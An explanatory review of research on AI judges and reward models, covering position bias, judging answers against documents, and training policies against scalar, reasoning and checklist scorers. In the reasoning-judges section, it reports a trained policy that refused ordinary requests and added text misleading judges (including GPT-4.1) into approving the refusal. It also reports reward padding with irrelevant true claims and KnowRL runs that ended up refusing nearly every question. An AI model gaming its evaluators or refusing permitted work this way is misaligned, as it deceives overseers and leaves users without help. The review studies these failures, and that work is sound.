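*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, but it made little difference to judgments about knowledge or safety and sometimes made them worse. On questions of factual recall, the two modes usually agreed. These results fit the JudgeBench pattern in which reasoning judges led on logic and code but not on knowledge.

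Repeated judgments seem to help more when instructions have several constraints. GLM-4.6 ranked responses on IF-RewardBench much better with reasoning than without it, and a vote over five judgments improved its ranking further.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84 percent of proofs at its default setting. About four times as much reasoning left agreement unchanged but raised the cost of 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61. For GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, moving from minimal to maximum reasoning raised agreement from 72 to 84 percent. *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of computer-use tasks, also found that extra reasoning helped weak judges by a few points and the strongest ones hardly at all.

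*LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually improved judgments of legal answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the level of reasoning affected neither accuracy nor leniency, but the judges in that test already averaged 96.5 percent accuracy, which left little room for improvement.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

A judge can score answer A higher than answer B and then choose B when it compares the two directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on 10,800 pairs of chat answers. GPT-4o's ratings on a 5-point scale conflicted with its pairwise verdicts in 28.0 percent of pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's did in 23.3 percent. These figures include pairs that the judge rated equally but then chose between, so some of the conflicts are ties on a coarse scale. Using a 100-point scale, weighting the possible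 ratings by their probability and averaging them reduced the rates to 22.6 and 14.9 percent.

A judge's pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can fit. It may also call A equal to C and C equal to B but prefer A to B. This can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. At least one of these contradictions appeared in 24.3 percent of the five-answer sets judged by GPT-4o and 15.2 percent of those judged by Llama-3.1-70B.

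These inconsistencies can't occur with a scalar reward model, because it gives each answer one number. Sorting the numbers always produces a consistent ranking, though not necessarily a correct one.

### The effect of answer order

The order of the answers can also change a pairwise verdict. Norman and colleagues measured how often this happened with reasoning switched off or minimized on models that reason by default. Repeat agreement in the table is Krippendorff's α between repeated runs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

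| Judge | Verdict changed with order, MT-Bench (%) | Verdict changed with order, JudgeBench (%) | Repeat agreement, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.974 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 0.933 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 18.8 | 0.878 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 | 0.892 |
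| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 | 0.979 |

The best judges show almost no position bias on these tests, but others show more. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, yet swapping the order of the answers changed more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts. Repeating a comparison in the same order would therefore make this judge look reliable without removing its bias.

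The size of the effect also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small overall preference for one position on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its choice depended on their order in 908 cases, and in 87 percent of those it chose whichever summary came second. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order reversed between 24 percent (GPT-OSS-120B) and 53 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) of forced choices, compared with about 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

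The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ, but this discards the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.7 and C 0.2 when A comes first, then A 0.4 and C 0.5 when C comes first. The verdicts conflict, but the probabilities add up to 1.1 for A and 0.7 for C, so A should win. By adding the probabilities from both orders, *TrustJudge* reduced GPT-4o's contradictions in sets of five answers from 24.3 to 6.0 percent and raised its agreement with the human-checked labels from 78.7 to 81.5 percent.

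Many unstable verdicts concern answers of nearly equal quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of 29 questions, found that two older judges often changed their preferred answer even when their separate scores barely differed. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such close pairs often matter least for recovering an overall ranking. That is reasonable when ranking answers by general quality, but a hard constraint can make a small difference decisive. If a user sets a 20-word limit and two equally clear explanations of the Moon's phases have 20 and 21 words, only the shorter one meets the limit.

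## Judging answers against supplied documents

Averaging ratings and swapping the order of answers make a judge more consistent, but they can't supply facts it lacks. Many applications do supply the facts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents for each question and a language model answers from them. A scorer can compare the answer with the same documents instead of relying on what it learned in training.

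| What the scorer receives besides the question and answer | What it has to do | How it could reject Moon answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recall the facts from its weights | It already knows that Earth's shadow doesn't cause the phases |
| The correct answer | Decide whether two answers agree | The correct answer gives a different cause |
| Source documents | Find the relevant passages and check the claims against them | An encyclopedia article gives a different cause |

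Documents also change which answer is right. Suppose the system retrieves an article about lunar craters that never mentions phases. Answer A is still true, but the article doesn't support it, so a system that must keep to its sources should decline to answer. Researchers call a response faithful if the documents support all its claims. Document quality also matters, and RewardAgent's average score fell slightly when it used Google search.

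### Checking against a known answer

Judging is easiest when the judge is given the correct answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B this way to produce training rewards in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. The model only had to decide whether a response meant the same as the reference answer, which exact string matching can't do when a name has several forms. Extra thinking is a less reliable substitute for a reference. When Qwen3-8B thought before answering trivia questions, 11.7 percent of its answers changed from wrong to right and 7.5 percent from right to wrong.

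Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested how large such a judge needs to be. They gave 16 small models the reference answers to questions from eight datasets and asked them whether two other models' solutions were correct. When the models gave one-word verdicts, accuracy in the Qwen3 series rose from 67.9 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 84.1 at 1.7 billion and 87.6 at 4 billion, but only to 89.5 at 14 billion.

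These accuracies are partly inflated, since one of the two models solved 95 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems and a judge that always answered "correct" would do well on its answers. Even with the reference, the best judges scored only 76 to 80 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 92 to 97 percent on mathematics.

### How ContextualJudgeBench ranks answers

Most RAG systems have documents but no reference answer. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench to test judges in this setting. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, some to questions and some to requests for summaries. The better response depends on four criteria, applied in order:

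1. Refusal: a response should answer if the documents contain the answer and decline if they don't.
2. Faithfulness: if both responses answer, the one that the documents support better wins.
3. Completeness: if both are equally faithful, the one that covers more of the essential information wins.
4. Conciseness: if both are equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

One question is whether *Star Wars* was a book or a film first. The supplied text dates the novelization to November 1976 and the film to 1977, so "the book" is correct, although a judge relying on memory might well choose the film. Another question is how much lower New Hampshire's largest lake lies than Lake Kanasatka. The documents give no elevations, so the correct response is to decline to answer. The incorrect response contains a difference of six feet, calculated from elevations that aren't in the documents,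 and it would still be incorrect if those figures were accurate.

Xu and colleagues took some response pairs from existing human annotations and built others by having language models write flawed responses or refusals. As on JudgeBench, a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the better response in both orders, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

| Prompted judge | Refusal, answer in documents | Refusal, answer missing | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries | Conciseness, questions | All eight parts |
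|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 15.3 | 55.3 |
| o3-mini | 95.2 | 34.4 | 76.4 | 58.0 | 20.8 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 20.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 50.8 | 12.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.6 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 43.2 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.4 | 29.7 |

The reasoning models score highest, but o1's average of 55.3 percent understates how well it checks facts. It judged 84.4 percent of the faithfulness pairs for questions correctly and did worst on conciseness, where the wrong response was usually much longer. That weakness came largely from the instructions. When the prompt named only the relevant criterion, o1's conciseness score for questions rose from 15.3 to 64.3 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 15.7 to 90.6 percent.

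The same change didn't help o1 detect when the documents lacked an answer (48.4 percent before, 47.2 after). Voting among three trained judges, or among ten samples from one judge, wasn't much better than a single judgment either.

### RAGferee's 4,000 training pairs

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models specifically for this task. They started with MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries with short web passages, and kept only queries that had an answer. They tried to replace each passage with the full web page it came from. If a page containing part of the answer was missing, they relabelled the query as unanswerable. The remaining pages were often on topic, which made these queries harder than ones with irrelevant documents.

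Fifteen open models wrote answers, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each one for relevance, support in the documents and appropriate refusal. For an answerable query, the chosen response was relevant and supported, while the rejected one was irrelevant, unsupported or both. For an unanswerable query, the chosen response declined and the rejected one tried to answer. This gave 5,000 pairs, a tenth of them for unanswerable queries, and 4,000 of the 5,000 were used for training.

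The main RAGferee models are scalar and trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The table compares them with older scalar models and with two models that judge pairs, o1 and the trained generative model SFRJudge. For these two, it gives the score from whichever order of responses produced the better result, so random guessing scores 50 percent in every row.

| Scorer | Refusal, answer in documents | Refusal, answer missing | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries | All eight parts |
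|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGferee, 24B | 92.4 | 81.6 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 75.2 |
| RAGferee, 12B | 92.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| RAGferee, 7B | 92.8 | 66.4 | 85.2 | 66.8 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward (2024), 27B | 88.8 | 23.2 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward (2024), 8B | 92.8 | 8.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 84.4 | 31.2 | 75.2 | 67.2 | 57.0 |
| SFRJudge, 70B | 92.4 | 46.0 | 75.6 | 65.2 | 62.1 |
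| o1 | 97.6 | 54.0 | 90.0 | 66.8 | 66.2 |

Coman and colleagues describe the result as a 15.5-point improvement that surpasses 70B-plus models trained on up to 2.4 million pairs. That description combines figures from different models. The 15.5-point lead is over the 27B Skywork model, which was trained on 80,000 pairs. The models trained on 2.4 million pairs were the 7B and 20B InternLM2 models. SFRJudge, the best 70B model, was trained on 680,000 pairs and trails by 13 points in its better order.

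The table understates the 24B RAGferee model's lead over o1, at 9 points, because o1 tended to prefer whichever response came second. o1 was right in both orders on 55.3 percent of pairs and in at least one order on 68.3 percent, so a single comparison in random order would be right about 62 percent of the time, 13 points behind the RAGferee model.

RAGferee's 9-point lead over o1 comes almost entirely from two of the eight parts. It leads by 28 points on unanswerable questions and by 42 on concise answers to questions. On faithfulness for questions, o1 is slightly ahead, but the gap is within sampling error for 250 pairs. RAGferee's lead seems to come more from its training on which response to prefer than from reading documents better than o1.

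### Why reward models prefer an answer to a refusal

The 8B Skywork model chose the correct refusal only 8 percent of the time, so it almost always preferred an invented answer. Xu and colleagues think the cause is training data that rarely includes justified refusals. Llama-3.1-8B judged 43.2 percent of the unanswerable pairs correctly in both orders. After further training produced SFRJudge-8B, that score fell to 22.0 percent, while the score on answerable pairs rose from 28.0 to 70.8 percent.

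A small amount of suitable data was enough to correct this. Trained on 1,000 pairs, the RAGferee models on average already beat every earlier model in the comparison. But when Coman and colleagues left out the documents and the labels for factual support, the 24B model's overall score dropped to 56.9 percent, and its score on unanswerable questions fell from 81.6 to 11.2. The experiment changed the pairs as well as the input, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing documents.

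The same team also trained generative versions from the same four base models. These scored 46.8 to 53.9 percent, compared with 70.0 to 75.2 for the scalar versions, but the generative versions got credit for a pair only if they chose the right answer in both orders. A model that does this on 50 percent of pairs could be right in 50 to 75 percent of single comparisons, so the scoring rule may explain much of the gap. The generative versions also named a winner without writing any reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence about judges that write out their reasoning.

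RAGferee's advantage disappeared on a second benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, where the 27B Skywork model scored 74.1 percent and the RAGferee models scored 59.2 to 63.1. Coman and colleagues suspect that the documents in this benchmark often don't matter. The Skywork model's score of 70.0 percent without them is good evidence for this. But the RAGferee models did better without the documents than with them, which suggests that their training can also cause errors. DeepSeek-V3 supplied all their training labels, and nobody compared those labels with human judgments.

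*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found the same weakness in other models. On ContextualJudgeBench, most open models and scalar reward models scored only slightly above chance and often preferred an answer to a justified refusal. A fine-tuned Ministral-8B scored highest, but it had an advantage because its training data included pairs from the benchmark. Many models favoured short responses, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a preference for long ones. The scoring method may explain the difference for the open models, because the researchers scored each response by the probability of the whole text, which usually falls as a response gets longer.

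### Judging one claim at a time

Pairwise verdicts don't show which statement in a response is unsupported. A judge can instead split the response into claims and check each one. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, defines the resulting score as

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims,

and the hallucination score as 1 minus this.

Suppose an answer makes four claims: the Moon orbits Earth, an orbit takes about a month, the Sun lights half of the Moon, and Earth's shadow causes the phases. If the supplied article supports only the first three, faithfulness is 0.75 and the hallucination score is 0.25, even though the false claim is the one that answers the question. Adding four more supported facts about the Moon would halve the hallucination score to 0.125 without correcting the false claim.

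Cherif compared this method with five other detectors on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using AUROC as the measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

| Detector | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its confidence in its own claims | 0.688 |
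| Self-consistency | Compares five answers to the same question | 0.638 |
| Entailment classifier | Estimates whether the evidence implies each claim | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Measures how much the meaning varies between answers | 0.527 |
| Claim-by-claim judge | Counts the supported claims | 0.510 |
| Retrieval and entailment | Searches for evidence, then checks each claim | 0.454 |

The judge rated right answers as slightly more suspicious than wrong ones, and even after Cherif reversed its scores, it did no better than chance. Reversing the retrieval method's scores made its result worse than the 0.546 its original scores would have given.

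The ranking is weak evidence against claim-by-claim judging with documents. Only one of the three datasets, Natural Questions, pairs its questions with source passages. The share of wrong answers also varied, from 93 percent on TruthfulQA to 74 percent on Natural Questions and 2.5 percent on ARC-Challenge. A rule that used only the dataset each answer came from would have an AUROC of about 0.91, far higher than any detector's.

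Claim-by-claim checking seems to work better when the documents are supplied. RAGAS, a widely used tool that measures faithfulness this way, chose the more faithful response in 78.8 percent of ContextualJudgeBench's question pairs. But it can be too strict when the documents only partly answer a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot on such questions, found that RAGAS agreed with hand labels on 15 of 20 answers, while a prompted judge agreed on 19. RAGAS had counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims.

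### How much size matters when the facts are in the prompt

Size made little difference among the models trained for the task. Increasing the Qwen-based RAGferee model from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised its overall score from 70.0 to 72.2 percent and its faithfulness score on questions from 85.2 to 86.8. MiniCheck, a 7B detector built to check claims against documents, scored 83.2 percent on faithfulness for questions and 70.4 for summaries, close to o1's results in the better of its two answer orders. But MiniCheck chose the correct refusal in only 20.4 percent of the pairs with unanswerable questions.

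Larger prompted judges still did better when given the same documents. Llama-3.1's faithfulness score for questions rose from 34.8 percent at 8 billion parameters to 58.0 percent at 70 billion. A small general model may lack the skill to read evidence carefully.

The choice of judge can also change the result. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku as the judge in the pilot, the measured rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 in Llama's. The pilot's author attributes most of the change to the Haiku judge's leniency.

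For checking short documents, a small model trained on a few thousand suitable pairs is a reasonable first choice, and a developer without such a model has more reason to pay for a large judge. Long documents are harder to check. Xu and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as documents and responses grew longer, and the longest inputs in the study were only about 10,000 tokens, far shorter than many contracts or technical manuals.

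## Training a language model against each kind of score

A small model that checks answers well may not be a good reward for training, because training puts far more pressure on a scorer than selection does. In best-of-N, a flaw in the scorer matters only if one of the N responses triggers it, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy learns from every score, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose a scorer overrates any answer that ends with a list of references, even invented ones, and the policy writes such an answer once in 10,000 attempts. In best-of-16 selection, only about 0.16 percent of prompts would have one among the candidates. A reinforcement learning run can score a million responses, which would include about 100 such answers even if they never became more common. But each inflated score would make the policy a little more likely to add a reference list, and eventually most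 answers would have one. The scorer's ratings keep rising during this process, called reward hacking, so detecting it requires a second measure of quality that isn't used in training.

### PPO with 17 scalar models

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT separately against 17 of their scalar reward models. They averaged each trained policy's results over nine tests. Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1 before this training.

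| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or a mix | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

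Among the nine reward models in the first row, accuracy on RewardBench 2 made no visible difference to the trained policy's score. The policy scored 60.2 when trained with the least accurate reward model and 59.8 with the most accurate. All nine policies scored close to the 60.3 that Tulu 3 8B reached with DPO, which needs no reward model.

The three Llama-based models had the highest scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but they improved the policy by 2.3 points at most. One of the models with reversed labels improved it as much. The mismatch between reward model and policy was fairly small, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training.

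The candidates for best-of-16 came from the same Tulu model that PPO started with, so the Llama-based reward models could distinguish its better responses from its worse ones, and the problem appeared only during training. Malik and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that scalar scores have no common scale, so the same penalty for drifting from the starting model can be too weak for one reward model and too strong for another. The gap remained when the team lowered the penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

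Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a strong reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. But sharing a base model doesn't always determine which reward model works best. Of four reward models, Skywork AI's Llama-based one was the best for training both a Qwen policy and a Llama policy. A short training run with each candidate is a better guide to how well it will work than its base model or benchmark score.

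### Judges that reason before they score

Reasoning judges might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Their standard of quality was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which rated responses from 0 to 9. They trained every smaller judge on these ratings.

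The smaller judges were Qwen3 models, fine-tuned on roughly 164,000 rated responses. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately, much as a scalar model does. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. They then practised with reinforcement learning, in which a predicted score ŝ earned

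reward = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81,

where s is the reference judge's score. A prediction that is 3 points off earns 0.89, and one that is 9 points off earns nothing.

The team used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge then rated the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's α multiplied by 100.

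| Judge used for training | Agreement with reference judge | Did the reference judge's ratings expose reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Yes |

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum rating of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge rated them lower and lower. Neither a larger judge nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this decline, though a larger judge delayed it. Agreement with the reference judge before training didn't predict the outcome, as the 4B reasoning judge agreed with it less often than the 14B non-reasoning judge.

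The reference judge's ratings kept rising for policies trained against the two fully trained reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judges that wrote an average of 43 or 200 reasoning tokens before scoring produced weaker policies than the judge that averaged 982. Training against an ordinary Qwen3 model that reasoned but had no training as a judge brought very little improvement.

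The high ratings were misleading. Liu and colleagues read responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 responses. The team rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

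The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is one of the standard judges for Arena-Hard-V2, a chat evaluation that compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model. The 8B Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, level with DeepSeek-R1 and just behind o3 at 92.4, but only 39.1 percent on difficult general prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, learned a different way to mislead GPT-4.1 and scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the difficult prompts. The policies built on Qwen models didn't reach the same level.

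The reference judge probably failed to detect the problem because the small judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. They likely shared its weaknesses, so a policy that exploited one judge could also get undeserved high ratings from the other. Without the imitation stage, policies still got undeserved high ratings from the judge that trained them, but the reference judge rated them low. A developer who trains with one language model and evaluates with another can therefore miss reward hacking completely. Reading a sample of responses is a simple safeguard, and Liu and colleagues found the problem this way.

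### Rewarding true claims

Factual training can draw on outside evidence, which gives the policy less room to persuade its judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward for long answers around VeriScore, a tool that extracts the checkable claims from a response and uses a language model to compare each one with Google search results. Their method has since become known as FactGRPO. If a response contains T claims and the search results support S of them,

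reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · w.

The first term is close to factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. The 1 in its denominator prevents division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, w is 1 if a prompted judge prefers the response to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. In the main version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1.

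True but irrelevant claims can raise this reward. Suppose a response to the Moon question makes four claims, three of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the starting model's response. Its reward is 3/5 + 0.1 = 0.70. Adding ten true facts about lunar craters raises the first term to 13/15, or 0.87, so the reward increases even if the judge now prefers the starting model's response. A correct answer with a single claim can earn at most 1/2 + 0.1 = 0.60, while an off-topic response that lists 13 true facts about craters earns 13/14, or 0.93.

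Chen and colleagues saw something similar in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. To test how much each part of the reward helped, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward. The win rate is the share of the trained model's responses that GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's.

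| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the lowest win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. A developer who looked only at the factual measures would have chosen the version trained with this reward. Adding the judge lowered precision by a few points but kept the answers relevant. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a trained preference reward model for the same purpose, along with a penalty for excessive length.

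The reward doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the team had first fine-tuned the model on its own most factual responses, which alone raised precision to 55.9 percent. They also trained the model with a faster version of VeriScore and measured precision with the original version, and no people checked the claims.

### The 2026 reproduction of FactGRPO

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce FactGRPO and four other training methods but could not fully reproduce any of them. Their FactGRPO run had 400 steps, about 11 percent of the published training, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent on requests for biographies and from 61.9 to 64.7 percent on general factual requests, but the number of supported claims fell on both.

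The reward in the first run accidentally left out the judge's term, but a second run with the full reward gave similar results. In one response from the first run, the policy had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, so it described what garden designers do. The factual term for this response was 0.93. In both runs, biographies with more true but irrelevant claims received higher rewards.

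The study clearly shows that the reward favours padding, but it does not clearly show that the policy learned to pad. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the starting model and 1.1 for the trained model. On general requests, it lowered the number by 4.0 and 4.4, respectively. Win rates fell in Chen and colleagues' longer runs, which is better evidence that this reward can change what a policy writes.

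Amatya and colleagues also tested the trained model on short questions from SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, and TruthfulQA, which covers topics on which many people hold false beliefs. Each percentage of wrong answers below is 100% minus the percentages of correct answers and abstentions.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SimpleQA: correct | Abstained | Wrong | TruthfulQA: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
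|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 10.8 | 47.6 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 5.4 | 41.6 | 53.0 | 23.6 | 36.5 | 39.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 36.8 | 40.1 |

On SimpleQA, accuracy rose by less than 2 points while the share of wrong answers more than tripled. On TruthfulQA, the model lost over 18 points of accuracy. Almost all of the change on both benchmarks came from fine-tuning on example responses, before the FactGRPO reward was applied. The results are therefore a reason for caution about the whole training procedure, but only weak evidence about the reward itself.

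### Rewards for admitting ignorance

SimpleQA accuracy also depends on how often a model tries to answer, which the reward can change. Suppose a policy has a probability p of answering correctly. If a correct answer gets a reward of +1 and anything else gets −1, the expected reward is 2p − 1 for an attempt and −1 for an abstention, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If abstaining gets 0 instead, guessing is better only when p is above one half.

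*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two rewards on four sets of questions with known answers. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| RLHF | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
| +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| +1 correct, 0 abstained, −1 wrong | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

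The three-level reward lowered accuracy by 8 points but cut wrong answers by 29 points. It is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a correct one. This would easily be true for medical or legal advice but might not be for a pub quiz.

Too much credit for abstaining can lead a policy to refuse too often. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, includes a reward term that gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If an attempt has probability p of being correct, its expected score is 3p − 1, so this term favors refusing when p is below two thirds. Several of their training runs ended with the policy refusing nearly every question, although a run with an initial fine-tuning stage and a lower learning rate did not.

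The published KnowRL model refused to answer 93.0 percent of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2 percent before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its accuracy in this test rose from 2.00 to 5.71 percent because the measure excludes refused questions. KnowRL's developers had reported a similar rise, from 1.92 to 4.56 percent.

Researchers at large AI developers are also experimenting with right-or-wrong rewards. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen team, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 30B reasoning model for correct answers to factual questions and steered it towards answering first and reasoning afterwards. Its SimpleQA accuracy rose from 18.9 to 28.3 percent, and its score on a mathematics competition didn't fall. The experiment doesn't show how Alibaba trains the models it releases.

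### Checklists and code for constraints

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow instructions. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, a scorer chose the better one, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. Only the scorer and the way of selecting the clearest pairs differed between methods.

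For the checklist method, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct looked at responses of varying quality to each instruction and listed the ways they could fail. It gave every item a weight, then scored each response on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores. The model also wrote a program for each item that code could check exactly, and the team averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the model's own score. In early runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the team gave every checklist an extra item requiring a direct response.

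The table shows the results on tests of constraints (the first three columns) and of general quality (the last two). The IFEval column gives the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint under the strict version of the test.

| Scorer that chose the pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
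| Skywork-Reward (2024), 27B scalar | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B scalar | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge with a checklist and code | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only one of these scorers that didn't lower any result. The same 72B judge did much worse without a checklist, so the judge's size can't explain the checklist's success. Skywork's scalar model was better for general chat, leading by almost 9 points on AlpacaEval.

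For hard constraints, the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On strict IFEval, the checklist improved the policy by 0.1 point, so its advantage was avoiding the losses of 2 to 5 points that came with the other scorers. Losses of that size are within the margin of error for a single comparison on IFEval's 541 prompts. On a looser version of the test, which tidies up each response before checking it, the Skywork-trained policy scored 75.8 percent, slightly more than the 75.0 it had before training, so its failures on the strict version may have been mostly minor matters of presentation.

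The comparison also used older scalar models. Skywork's 2025 models are far better at recognising constraint violations and might have produced better results. DPO uses responses fixed before training begins, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit flaws in any of the scorers than it would in online reinforcement learning.

As in the PPO experiments, benchmark accuracy poorly predicted how well a method worked in training. The checklist method scored 80.7 percent on the harder chat questions in the first RewardBench, while the Skywork model scored 89.9 percent. On safety, they scored 71.4 and 93.0 percent respectively, so a developer who trains with checklists would still need another reward for safe behaviour.

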